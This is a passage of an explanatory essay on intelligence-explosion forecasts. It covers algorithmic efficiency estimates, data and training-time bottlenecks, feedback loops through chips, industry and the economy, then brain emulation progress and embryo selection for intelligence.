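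*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Ho and colleagues, estimated the total gain over about nine years at roughly 20,000-fold. It credited the transformer with a factor of about seven, but noted that this might be too low if the transformer also made it easier to use more compute effectively. Gundlach and colleagues think it did. In their reconstruction of progress from 2017 to 2023, switching to the transformer contributed a factor of 352 at the scale of 2023, and switching from Kaplan's recipe to Hoffmann's contributed 3.7. Measured logarithmically, these two changes make up 88% of the 3,360-fold gain the team could account for.

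Software progress can appear steady because compute is growing, even when algorithms are not improving. The compute used for notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year. As laboratories trained larger transformers, the transformer seemed more efficient each year relative to an LSTM, even if nobody had improved it. The measured gain would have been zero if the comparison had been with the previous year's transformer instead.

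The reconstruction extrapolates curves from tiny models across many orders of magnitude, so the factor of 352 is very uncertain. The direction of the result is harder to dismiss, and it supports the view that AI's rise is part of a general technological advance.

If hardware were frozen today, laboratories would keep their transformers and the chips that make them effective, but they couldn't move to larger scales, where some new ideas first become useful. The compute needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, gives a rough idea of progress without larger scales. It fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, so efficiency at this fixed level of performance doubled about every 15 months, compared with every nine months in the broader estimate for image recognition. If *r* fell in the same proportion, Ho and Whitfill's central value for computer vision would drop from 1.26 to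 about 0.7.

That calculation may be too pessimistic, since few researchers were trying to reduce the computing power that a model as weak as AlexNet needs. It still shows that a plausible correction for scale can turn acceleration into a slowdown.

### Where data would run out

AI systems also need data to learn from, and Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet data is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028. Paying experts to demonstrate good work helps only until AI systems become better than the experts.

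In mathematics and programming, developers have found a way round this. A model makes many attempts at a problem, a program checks which succeed, and the model learns from the results. The model produces these synthetic data itself, so the supply depends mainly on compute. AI research is partly suited to this method, because an AI system can change a training program, run it and measure whether the new version learns faster. Data therefore look less likely than compute to stop AI systems from improving the efficiency of their own algorithms.

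In other fields, no program can check the answer quickly. A proposed drug has to be tested in cells, animals and eventually people, and the results are slow and noisy. It may never become clear whether a business plan or a legal argument was good. Ord adds that existing training data lack much of the knowledge that depends on context or is hard to put into words. He doubts that current designs, even with unlimited compute, would succeed at tasks that have no clear procedure for rating the results.

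A laboratory's own measurements could conceal this problem. For example, METR's measure of the length of tasks that AI systems can complete could in principle rise to infinity. Ord points out that this would only mean the systems were perfectly reliable on the kinds of task tested. They might still be poor at learning from few examples or having original ideas.

A shortage of data could therefore lead to the narrow kind of self-improvement that Cunningham and colleagues describe. The shortage would matter less if skill at checkable work carries over to other work, or if AI researchers invent methods that learn from much less data. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument by Ho and colleagues that most algorithmic progress has in effect let models learn more from the same data, which would mean that data won't become a bottleneck. But learning more from existing data doesn't help with facts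 that the data don't contain.

### How long each round takes

Even with enough chips and data, each round of improvement takes time, which Ord calls the generation time. This affects how fast the feedback proceeds, as the delayed neutrons did in Fermi's pile.

Many equations for an intelligence explosion produce a vertical asymptote, a date before which capability passes every finite level. Few people, if any, expect this to happen literally, but the asymptote affects how sudden an explosion looks in a forecast. Ever shorter rounds are necessary for an asymptote but not sufficient. The full theorem that Ord proves has two conditions:

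- The generation times must shrink so fast that infinitely many of them add up to a finite time, as the doublings do in Chalmers's speed explosion. Rounds of 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on never stop adding up, although each is shorter than the last.
- The improvements must add up to more than any finite amount. They don't have to get larger, and can even shrink, as long as they don't shrink too fast.

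If rounds of improvement don't shorten fast enough, larger improvements can't make a system's efficiency infinite in a finite time. If each round took three months and squared the efficiency, starting at 2, efficiency would reach 65,536 after a year and exceed 10⁷⁷ after two, but it would still be finite at every later date. Observers could easily mistake such a process for one with an asymptote. Ord shows that if capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after and so on, growth would be faster than exponential but have no asymptote, although many existing models would imply one.

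The length of a round of improvement depends on what the AI is improving. An AI system can rewrite its scaffold in seconds, but designing a better initial training process takes months. The scaffold is the software that lets a model use tools and organize its work. Ord expects the fast kinds of improvement to run out quickly unless the slower ones continue, because a fixed model can gain only so much from a better scaffold.

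Retraining from scratch is the most obvious delay. Chan and colleagues note that training runs can take three months or more. If efficiency triples every year, it grows about 59,000-fold in ten years. With three months of training per generation, the same gain would take 16 generations, or four years, if each generation doubled efficiency, and five generations, or 15 months, if each increased it tenfold. A fixed training time therefore doesn't prevent an intelligence explosion, but it requires each new model to be a much bigger step than the last few have been.

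A laboratory can use more efficient algorithms to shorten its training runs or to give its models more effective training, but doing more of one leaves less of the gain for the other. If its algorithms become four times as efficient, it can train an equally good model in a quarter of the time, give a model four times as much effective training in the same time, or give it twice as much in half the time. If efficiency quadrupled before every run and the laboratory always chose the last option, an endless series of runs lasting 3 months, 6 weeks, 3 weeks and so on would fit into six months. In practice, a run would still take some minimum time, because many steps of a calculation have to follow one another.

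Developers can also keep improving an existing model with further training and better tools. Chan and colleagues consider this a possible way to avoid long training runs but don't know how much it can achieve. They have no direct evidence on how much time-consuming steps would slow an automated laboratory.

Adding researchers can't remove every delay, because some experiments depend on the results of earlier ones. The usual growth equation sets no firm limit on how much research can happen at once, so it implies that an infinite workforce would make infinite progress immediately. Ho and Whitfill object that even infinitely many copies of the AI researcher Alec Radford couldn't do that in five minutes. They mention an alternative by the economist Phil Trammell, in which the current quality of software limits how much a sudden increase in research can add, but its key quantities are harder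 to estimate.

Ord thinks progress during an explosion might accelerate while AI shortened the rounds, then grow exponentially at a much faster but steady rate once the rounds couldn't get any shorter, and finally level off. This seems more realistic than a curve that shoots up to infinity, and the exponential phase could still compress years of progress into months. Time seems more likely to slow an explosion than to prevent one.

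### An experiment that could decide it

Ho and Whitfill propose experiments because past spending can't show the separate effects of labour, compute and data. They suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much software progress each group makes. They also suggest testing whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones, and measuring how much of past software progress came from better data.

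Cunningham and colleagues would randomize labour and compute, giving some teams more people, some more chips and some more of both. This would be expensive with human researchers, so they suggest using AI labour instead. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

The survey would probably not settle much, even if the managers' guesses were accurate. In the equal-weight formula, doubling labour on fixed compute raises research effort by 33% at an elasticity of 0.5 and by 46% at an elasticity of 2, a difference few managers could detect. With a hundred times the labour, research effort doubles at an elasticity of 0.5 and rises thirtyfold at an elasticity of 2.

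The most informative experiment would use AI systems as the researchers, because a laboratory can vary their number a hundredfold. The laboratory would randomly assign each team 1, 10 or 100 times a baseline amount of AI labour, give every team the same compute for experiments, and let them work for several months. It would then train large models with each team's best algorithms to check whether the gains hold at scale. If the largest teams achieved only about twice as much as the smallest, compute would already be a severe bottleneck. If they achieved many times as much and the gains held at scale, the compute objection would be much weaker.

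Such a trial would need enough chips for near-frontier training runs, so only a few companies could run it. It would also measure today's AI researchers, and later ones might design better experiments or run into new obstacles. Ho and Whitfill themselves doubt that experiments will fully resolve the debate. Laboratories could meanwhile publish a simpler figure, the generation time. Ord suggests governments might require them to report it for both initial training and later reinforcement learning.

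## The part played by chip making, the economy and physical experiment

Even if better software can't keep AI progress accelerating by itself, AI systems could also design better chips and build more of them. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes three feedback loops:

- In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, training data and the ways people use a finished model, which makes the next AI more capable.
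- In the chip technology loop, AI does the research of companies such as Nvidia, which designs chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which builds the machines that print their circuits. Existing factories then turn out better chips.
- In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chip factories and do all the work this involves, including mining the raw materials.

The loops differ greatly in speed. The main delay in the software loop comes from training runs, which take about three months. Factories have to adopt a new chip technology and then need many months to make a useful stock of chips. A new factory takes years to build.

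Forethought expects AI to take over the loops in the same order. Software research happens entirely on computers, and AI laboratories can collect data on how their own staff do it. Chip research is more varied, people learn much of the skill through apprenticeship, and researchers have to test their ideas on physical hardware. Chip production also needs advanced robots, and robotics has been one of the slower areas of AI to progress.

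### What each kind of explosion needs

Each loop would probably keep running after the next one began, so Forethought describes three types of explosion. A software explosion uses only the software loop, an AI-technology explosion adds chip technology, and a full-stack explosion adds chip production.

Forethought estimates how far software, chip technology and chip production could each raise effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If the first AI to match top human experts takes 10²⁹ operations to train, it will be about 100,000 times less efficient than a person, who learns with around 10²⁴. Forethought guesses that software could eventually become another ten million times more efficient than the brain, for a total gain of 10¹². Chips might improve a hundredfold with current methods and a millionfold before they reach Landauer's limit,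 the minimum energy that ordinary computation requires. Chip production could grow by a factor of 10⁵ on energy captured on Earth, and by another 10⁹ if people captured all the energy the Sun gives off.

| Explosion | Other technology that must keep advancing | What could stand still | Longest delay | Room for growth in effective compute | Chance that progress accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
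| Software | None, if existing chips and power stations keep working | Everything outside AI software | Months | 10¹² | About 50% |
| AI-technology | Chip design, chip materials and the machines that make chips | Robotics, mining, construction and the number of chip factories | Many months | 10¹⁸ | About 75% |
| Full-stack | Chip technology and robotics; mining, construction and energy supply must expand, partly with existing methods | Fields that contribute little to making chips, such as medicine | Years | 10²³ on Earth | About 90% |

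The percentages are rough judgements for the case where AI has fully automated the work in question, and they don't account for regulation or war. The estimate for chips has the best historical support, since each doubling of hardware research has produced roughly five doublings of computing power per dollar. That figure will be lower for research labour alone and will fall as chips approach their physical limits.

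The explosions most likely to accelerate are the slowest to start. In Forethought's "gradual" scenario, software and chip technology together are too weak to drive an explosion, and a full-stack explosion begins at about the pace of 2020 to 2024. In the "bumpy" scenario, a software explosion makes AI about a thousand times more efficient and then fades, and the other loops take over later. In both scenarios, AI far beyond human ability arrives only after long delays and industrial expansion, so a halt in chipmaking could prevent it. In the "rapid" scenario, a software explosion of at least a millionfold within months improves technology enough to shorten the delays in the other loops.

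An explosion that depends on more kinds of technology would also involve different countries. Forethought thinks a software explosion could happen inside one American company. An AI-technology explosion would need suppliers in places such as Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, and a full-stack explosion might favour countries that can expand heavy industry quickly, such as China.

### How loops that are too weak alone can accelerate together

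A small extension of the reasoning behind *r* shows how loops add up. Suppose AI systems do all the research on both software and chips:

1. When cumulative research effort doubles, the efficiency of software doubles *r* times and the performance of chips doubles *q* times.
2. The number of AI researchers a laboratory can run is proportional to software efficiency multiplied by chip performance, so it doubles *r* + *q* times.
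3. If *r* + *q* is above 1, each doubling of research effort more than doubles the workforce, and progress accelerates.

For language models, *r* is 0.63 if compute accounts for two-thirds of the work of research. At that value, software progress on fixed hardware would fade, but software and chip progress together would accelerate if chip research contributed only a little more than 0.37. This calculation assumes that new chips replace old ones immediately, so it shows whether progress would accelerate but not how soon.

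Population and technology may have accelerated each other's growth in human history. Ord discusses a 1993 model by the economist Michael Kremer, in which more people have more ideas and better technology supports more people. In models of the kind Ord describes, a fixed population can't sustain even exponential progress, because ideas get harder to find. But in Kremer's model, the feedback between population and technology makes both grow faster than exponentially.

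Money can close a loop too. More capable AI earns more, and the income pays for more compute and data. Cunningham and colleagues add these economic loops to their model and find that self-sustaining acceleration requires

*ca*/(1 − *s*) + *y*(*t* + *d*) + *ay*(*e* + *k*)/(1 − *s*) > 1

Each letter is the percentage by which one thing rises when another rises by 1%:

- *a*, *t* and *d* are the effects of algorithmic efficiency, training compute and data on AI's capabilities.
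- *c*, *e* and *k* are the effects of capabilities, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers on the pace of algorithmic improvement.
- *s* is the effect of algorithmic efficiency on the pace of its own improvement, apart from any help from AI. It is below 1 because ideas get harder to find.
- *y* is the effect of capabilities on income.

For example, let *a* = 0.6, *c* = 0.5, *s* = 0.4, *y* = 0.5, *t* = 0.6, *d* = 0.1, *e* = 0.3 and *k* = 0.1. These values are invented, since nobody has measured most of them. The loop in which AI improves algorithms has a strength of 0.5. Spending income on training compute and data adds 0.35, and spending it on research compute adds 0.2, for a total of 1.05. If AI earned nothing, *y* would be zero and the total would be 0.5.

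This condition has no term for better chips. Income could buy more chips of an existing design, so an explosion of this kind would depend on industrial production but not on progress in industry. The economic loops could therefore continue through the mildest stall, in which factories keep running but nobody outside AI invents anything. They would not continue if the stock of machines also stopped growing.

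Cunningham and colleagues think the loop already operates within AI companies, whose revenue has roughly tripled each year. But outside investment pays for most of the laboratories' spending, so for now the loop depends mainly on investors' expectations. The effect on the wider economy is still small. In a survey they cite of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. Funding can also run short, because an AI company can't keep tripling its spending for long in an economy that grows by a few per cent a year.

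### Which technologies matter most

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an entire economy in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive, meaning faster than exponential, if these feedback loops together outweigh the effect of ideas getting harder to find. In one simple simulation, AI does all software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors, and output becomes infinite within six years.

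Their non-technical account, *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, estimates that AI would cause explosive growth if it took over 13% of tasks in every sector, while 8% would only double the economy's long-run growth rate. Just above the threshold, however, growth might take many decades to become extreme, so an economy could cross it years before anyone noticed.

The 13% figure also assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between tasks, which is optimistic. With a lower elasticity, the tasks that only people can do would hold back everything else. Davidson and colleagues reply that growth can still explode if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. This adds the requirement that AI keep getting better at different kinds of work.

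In the model, some technologies matter far more than others. Automating a task in hardware research does about ten times as much to bring about explosive growth as automating a task in the production of final goods, according to the authors' summary, though the paper itself gives about five times. A better way to print circuits makes every later AI system cheaper to train and run, while improvements in running restaurants help AI mainly by freeing money for investment.

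If better software alone is not enough for an intelligence explosion, the explosion also depends on chips, the machines that make them, electricity and perhaps robots. This weakens the claim that an explosion could happen even if other technology stalled, although a halt in drug development or aircraft design would hardly matter. The explosion would still depend on far fewer technologies than in Kurzweil's picture, where many accelerate together, and the research that keeps the feedback loops going would still come from greater intelligence.

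### Thinking and experiment

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued in *Thinkism* (2008) that even if an intelligence explosion happened, the rest of technology would not automatically follow. "Thinkism" is his name for the belief that enough intelligence can solve problems by thought alone. He argued that nobody can work out how the body ages just by thinking about the existing literature, because much of the necessary data doesn't exist yet. Experiments on living things would still take days, months or years, because a scientist's greater intelligence doesn't speed up a cell's metabolism. He made a similar point about physics, where researchers a thousand times more intelligent than today's would still need a particle collider.

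This is a strong objection to the idea that superintelligence would cure ageing almost immediately. It is a weaker objection to a software explosion, because experiments in AI research are usually calculations run on chips. It applies more to chip technology, where someone has to make and measure new materials or devices.

One reply is that simulation can replace many physical experiments. DeepMind's AlphaFold, for example, predicts in minutes or hours many protein shapes that once took laboratories months or years to determine. But AlphaFold learned from structures that biologists had spent decades measuring. Kelly argued in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017) that simulations run faster than reality only because they leave something out. Researchers still have to check in the real world whether the omissions matter.

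A more promising reply is that greater intelligence can improve experimental design. Suppose exactly one of 1,024 compounds kills a bacterium, and each test takes a month. A chemist who tests them one at a time might need 85 years. A cleverer chemist could mix the compounds into ten pools, putting each compound in a different combination of pools, and test all ten pools at once. After a month, the pattern of results would identify the right compound. Intelligence makes this search up to a thousand times faster, even though each test still takes a month.

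But the month remains, and testing whether a drug adds ten years to people's lives could take decades. A superintelligence might find a chemical marker in the blood that predicts the result early, but somebody would have to confirm that it was reliable. Kelly is right that physical processes set a minimum time for some discoveries, but his argument doesn't show that present research is close to that minimum.

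### Weak links

Experiments are one example of a bottleneck in production. The economist Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, compares production to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. Computers can invert matrices extremely fast, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. He argues that economic growth will accelerate only after machines take over the vast majority of the weak links, which delays the largest gains.

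In the journal version of the essay, Jones notes that people now have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s, but are not 100 million times as productive. The formula for substitution between inputs shows why. If software makes up 2% of the economy and the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, an infinite amount of software raises output by only about 2%, because 1/(1 − 0.02) is about 1.02. If the elasticity is 1, as in the simplest version of Davidson and colleagues' model, a millionfold increase in software raises output by 32%, and further increases continue to raise it.

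Past automation gives some support to Jones. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) finds that machines' productivity at individual tasks has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than workers'. Automation therefore helps mainly by moving tasks from slowly improving people to rapidly improving machines. Markus' Academy's summary of a talk by the two economists, *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), attributes around half of past growth to automation. Yet growth in the United States has stayed near 2% a year for 150 years, so automation sustained growth but did not accelerate it.

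Forecasts from this approach depend heavily on how quickly automation spreads. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) reports that an earlier draft by Jones and Tonetti suggested AI would raise output by 4% by 2040 and that a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. In their fastest scenario, in which everything improves as quickly as computer chips have, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts at least 30% by then, on the view that automation will come sooner. The economy doubles about every six years at 13% and in a little over two and a half at 30%, which is still slow compared with a software explosion.

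The argument from weak links is much less convincing if machines can do every task, and Jones himself considers it distinctly possible that growth will then accelerate. Kelly's limits would still remain, because cells don't divide faster when a machine replaces the scientist.

### How AI research could speed up while the economy does not

Cunningham and colleagues describe AI that improves mainly at optimizing algorithms by distinguishing "narrow" capabilities, which help AI systems improve algorithms, from "broad" capabilities, which raise economic output. The loop in which AI improves its own algorithms requires only narrow capabilities.

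Their condition for broad capabilities to accelerate too has an extra term. Suppose the feedback through narrow capabilities has a total strength of 1.2, so progress in algorithms accelerates, but each 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency reduces the effect of later gains on broad capabilities by 0.3%. The total for broad capabilities is then 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9. Since this is below 1, AI would get better at other work more and more slowly even as its algorithms improved faster and faster.

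AI might accelerate only in narrow capabilities if a shortage of data held it back in management or medicine but not in optimizing code. Mathematicians might then get solutions to old problems, and chemists might discover new materials by calculation, while hospitals changed little. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. They add that a narrow acceleration could lead to a broad one, for instance if a narrow system found algorithms that let AI learn a new job from very little data.

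Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. Programmers still have to decide what to build, review the code, test it and fit it together. If writing code were 36% of the work behind a release and AI made that part 2.8 times as fast while the rest took as long as before, releases would rise by 30%. With the same division of work, even instant coding would raise releases by only 56%.

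That calculation is only an illustration, because 180% is the top of the study's range, AI may help with other parts of the work, and releases can differ in size and quality. Still, the result suggests that the amount of code AI writes is not a reliable measure of progress, including progress in AI research. Like Engelbart's failure, it is weaker evidence about AI that replaces people.

### Robots that build robots

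Construction would be less of a constraint if machines could build more machines. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought call this an industrial explosion in their 2025 essay of that name. They expect it to begin with AI directing human workers, which might raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots would then replace the workers. With roughly current physical technology, the stock of robots and factories might double about once a year. Much later, the number of microscopic machines might double in days or weeks.

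The feedback is easier to establish here than in software. Twice as many robots can build twice as many new robots, so growth is exponential even if the design never changes. Forethought argues that if the robots also improve their own design at all, growth will accelerate. Scarce raw materials could prevent this, although innovation has more than made up for such shortages in the past. Forethought points out that fruit flies, brains included, can double their numbers in days, so fast replication is physically possible. It adds that a fly's brain can't run arbitrary software, and that general-purpose chips might take longer to make.

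Economists Trammell and Korinek conclude that economic growth would rise dramatically if machines did all the work of production, including making more machines, even without automated research. Automating research would speed up this rise but might not be enough to produce it alone. That counts against the idea that self-improving minds are the only possible source of explosive growth. But the result is about output, which could double every year without the machines becoming any more intelligent. The machines would also have to be very capable from the start to run every factory and mine without people.

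An industrial explosion would therefore let greater intelligence speed up much of the rest of technology, but with a delay. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* suggests that the feedback loops outside algorithms could take five to twenty years, compared with a few months for the algorithmic one. A superintelligence might shorten the delay by designing better robots and factories, but it would have to build the first of them with existing equipment.

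A self-expanding robot industry would also need permission to build. According to Cunningham and colleagues, local opposition in the United States stopped at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. The robot industry would need far more land and power than those projects, as well as its own mines.

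## Brain emulation and the enhancement of human minds

Chip factories would slow AI's feedback loops, but the other routes to greater intelligence also have delays. People could copy existing brains into computers, choose or edit their children's genes, connect brains to devices, or organise themselves better. Whether any of these could lead to an intelligence explosion depends on how soon the improved minds could help produce the next improvement.

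### How to copy a brain

After a workshop in Oxford in 2007, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, drew up a roadmap for copying a human brain:

1. Scanning: technicians preserve a brain chemically after death, cut it into extremely thin slices and image them under microscopes.
2. Interpretation: software lines up the images, traces each neuron from slice to slice, finds the synapses (the junctions where neurons pass signals to one another) and estimates how each one behaves.
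3. Simulation: a computer runs the resulting model, together with a simulated body and surroundings.

Brain emulation is attractive because nobody has to work out how intelligence arises. The builders need a complete list of the brain's parts and the rules for how each part changes over time. If both are right, the copy should think as the original did.

But the builders can't include every atom, so they need a level of detail below which nothing affects thinking. Computers have such a level, so a program that imitates an old computer can reproduce the bits in its memory and ignore the currents in its circuits. Turbulent fluids don't, because the large swirls depend on the small ones. Sandberg and Bostrom said that emulation would be infeasible if brains were like turbulence in this respect.

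Most people at the workshop expected the right level of detail to be somewhere between networks of simple firing neurons and models that track chemicals inside each cell. The computing power needed varies enormously with the level chosen. The table gives the years when Sandberg and Bostrom expected $1 million to buy enough computing power to emulate one human brain.

| What the model includes | Operations per second | Year, on the supercomputer trend | Year, on the ordinary computer trend |
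|---|---|---|---|
| Firing neurons and their connections | 10¹⁸ | 2019 | 2042 |
| Also the electrical state of each part of each neuron | 10²² | 2033 | 2068 |
| Also the chemicals in each part | 10²⁵ | 2044 | 2087 |

The 2019 forecast was far too optimistic. Performing 10¹⁸ operations per second still takes about 15,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

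Emulation also depends on many other technologies. Computers have a mass market that pays for their improvement, and microscopes and image software have a smaller one in research. But hardly anyone outside this field needs to handle vast numbers of brain slices or work out what a synapse does from a picture of it. Sandberg and Bostrom warned that slow progress in one technology could hold back the rest, though they saw none that had to come first. If technology outside AI stalled today, emulation would probably remain out of reach unless AI could make up for all the missing technology.

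### Worms, flies and mice

In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom saw no obstacle to immediately attempting to emulate an invertebrate. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) reviewed progress since then in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. Maps of brain wiring had improved enormously, but no model of any animal scored well on all ten features they rated.

| Animal | Neurons | How much of the wiring researchers have mapped | What models can do |
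|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | About 300 | All of it, in several individuals | Crawl realistically and respond to simple cues |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | All of it | Predict how circuits for feeding and grooming respond |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre, or 0.2% of the brain | Imitate pieces of cortex, with much of the wiring inferred |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, or about a millionth of the brain, mostly unchecked | Show that computers can run simplified models of nearly human size |

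The worm is the most discouraging case. Biologists published its wiring in 1986, after about 15 years of work, but nobody has faithfully emulated it yet. One reason is that wiring doesn't fully determine where signals go. Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons in the worm's head and measured how signals spread between 23,433 pairs of them. The signals often didn't follow the wiring diagram, because neurons also influence one another with chemicals released outside the synapses. The worm's genes encode more than 300 small proteins of this kind. Nearly all the existing maps were made with electron microscopes, which reveal very little about these proteins.

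Results from the fly are more encouraging. Philip Shiu and colleagues built a model of more than 127,000 neurons from the wiring map. They adjusted only one number, the overall strength of a synapse, and the model got 91% of 164 experimental predictions right. So wiring is informative about some fixed behaviours even without much chemical detail. But the model leaves out hormones and most chemical signalling, and its neurons are silent until something stimulates them.

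In March 2026 Eon Systems, a company that employs Shiu, connected this model to a simulated body. According to the company's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), simulated taste and touch activate sensory neurons in the brain model. The program then reads a handful of the neurons that carry commands to the body (a real fly has more than 1,000) and uses them to steer software already trained to walk like a fly. Every 15 milliseconds the body's new position changes what the brain senses. The simulated fly walks to food, stops to groom and eats.

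According to Carboncopies, a group that promotes brain emulation, Eon's chief executive seemed to confirm on X that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. Two weeks later, Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington showed that a simulated fly body could be trained to walk when connected to a model of a worm's nervous system, as reported in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. Walking is therefore poor evidence that a brain model is right. Shiu himself told The Transmitter that the company's fly was not a full copy.

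Zanichelli and colleagues make the same distinction using a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood event missing from the diary, it would probably make something up. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it didn't. For an intelligence explosion, the copy would need whatever lets a scientist solve an unsolved problem, and that is much harder to check than the ability to walk.

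Maps of the fly's nervous system keep improving. One published in *Nature* in June 2026 covers the entire system, according to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*. This map may let future models use more of the fly's own wiring to control the body.

The next big step is mapping a whole mouse brain. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust of $200 million to $300 million for the imaging and another $7 billion to $21 billion for people to correct the computer's tracing. The imaging would take twenty electron microscopes about five years. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the newest AI tracing methods have since cut the cost of correction to roughly that of imaging for cubic-millimetre samples. If the same held for the whole brain, the total would fall to perhaps half a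 billion dollars.

The cost per neuron has dropped from about $16,500 for the worm to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae, but a human brain would still be far too expensive. At $100 each, its 86 billion neurons would cost $8.6 trillion.

Recording what neurons do is harder to scale up than mapping them, because technicians can spend years imaging a dead brain but can only record from a living one. The best simultaneous recordings so far cover about 80% of a zebrafish larva's brain, half of the worm's neurons and 1% of a mouse's. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore want researchers to learn from small animals how to infer a neuron's behaviour from its structure and chemistry, then apply the same rules to mammals, though nobody knows whether the rules will carry over.

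### Learning, and how long the first human copy would take

Most of these models have fixed connections, so they can't learn. A real brain changes its synapses over seconds to hours and grows new ones over days or weeks. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 LessWrong memo, argues that these slow changes are the most uncertain part of emulating a brain. It predicts that a copy with fixed connections would behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but not much longer. A copy of a scientist would be of little use for research if it couldn't remember a result from earlier the same day.

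Microscopes that can resolve individual synapses destroy the tissue, so nobody can look at the same synapse before and after an hour of learning. Researchers could instead grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them in many ways and examine different samples at different times. According to the memo, a million measurements would cost about $100 million and a hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion. Nobody knows which number of measurements is closer to what is needed. But the rules by which synapses change would probably be much the same in everyone, so most of this cost would arise only once.

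The memo's estimates are rough, and many were made with the help of an AI system, but they help show which delays would remain even if the thinking took no time. The most promising scanning method swells brain tissue in a gel until the synapses are visible under ordinary light microscopes, and it also preserves chemical labels. Scanning a human brain this way in one year would take about 16,000 microscopes and 1,000 to 2,000 laboratory workers. A three-month scan would need four times as many of each, and the chemical preparation alone takes several weeks.

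A careful team would also test the whole process on mice first, because a scan that missed some essential detail would have destroyed the brain for nothing. The author concludes that even if superintelligent AI designed the work, the first human emulation would take at least six months and probably over a year.

Without such help, emulating a human brain would take far longer. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes it as probably a few decades away. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on it, so a large increase in funding could shorten that time, though money would help less with understanding synapses than with getting microscopes.

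### Why speed and copies would come first

An emulated physicist would initially be as good at physics as the person whose brain it was. As MIRI points out, emulation would lead first to faster minds and to many copies working in parallel, and only later, if at all, to greater intelligence. The route is attractive because its builders wouldn't have to understand why a brain works, but without that understanding they wouldn't know how to make it work better.

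The first copies might not be fast or numerous. The 2026 memo estimates that one emulation running at normal human speed would need the equivalent of 10,000 to 40,000 H100 chips, mainly to hold the state of 170 trillion synapses in memory. It also uses a forecast that the world will have 100 million such chips by the end of 2027. At 20,000 chips per emulation, all of them could run 5,000 emulations, and 1% of them could run 50. Adding 50 tireless scientists would be useful but wouldn't transform research.

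A feedback loop could then begin. Emulated programmers could make the emulation software more efficient, so that the same chips ran more minds or ran them faster. Ten doublings of efficiency would turn 50 emulations into about 51,000. Emulated neuroscientists could also experiment on copies of brains, altering one type of synapse, testing the result and restoring the saved version if the result was worse. Surgeons can't undo such a change in a living person, and ethics committees wouldn't let them try it. Experiments on the copies would raise the same ethical objection if the copies could suffer.

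A trial of this kind might take days instead of decades, so nearly all the delay on this route comes before the first emulation. Nobody has data to estimate the returns to research on emulation software, because there is nothing yet to improve. The first gains might be large, since early models would probably include a lot of biological detail that turned out not to matter. After that, as with AI, further progress would depend on whether each improvement helped enough to produce the next.

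The effect of a stall would therefore depend on its timing. If other technology stopped advancing after the first learning emulation, the loop could continue on existing chips, much like a software intelligence explosion.

### Choosing among embryos

Intelligence amplification means raising the intelligence of biological humans. The best-developed proposal for a large and lasting gain is to select embryos. Couples who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) often have several embryos to choose from. A laboratory can read each embryo's DNA and add up the tiny effects of thousands of genetic variants to predict how the child would score on intelligence tests. The parents then pick the embryo with the highest prediction.

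The expected gain over choosing at random is

gain = (expected maximum of *n* draws) × (spread of predicted scores among siblings)

where *n* is the number of embryos, and the draws come from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The expected maximum is 0.56 for two draws, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. The spread is the standard deviation of the predictions, in IQ points, and follows from four steps:

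1. IQ has a standard deviation of 15, so its variance is 225.
2. If a predictor captures genetic effects that account for half of that variance, its predictions have a variance of 112.5 across the population.
3. About half of such genetic variance occurs between children of the same parents, which leaves 56.25.
4. The square root of 56.25 is 7.5.

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom used this spread in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014). For the best of ten embryos, they calculated a gain of 1.54 × 7.5, or about 11.5 points.

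Their predictor was hypothetical, and existing ones are much less accurate. In 2018, James Lee and colleagues published one that explained 7% to 10% of the differences in cognitive test scores. Even this figure overstates how well the predictor distinguishes siblings. Parents who carry favourable variants also tend to provide homes that help children do well on tests, so the prediction partly reflects the home, which siblings share. For a predictor that explains a share *v* of the variance through the child's own genes, the spread is 15 × √(*v*/2).

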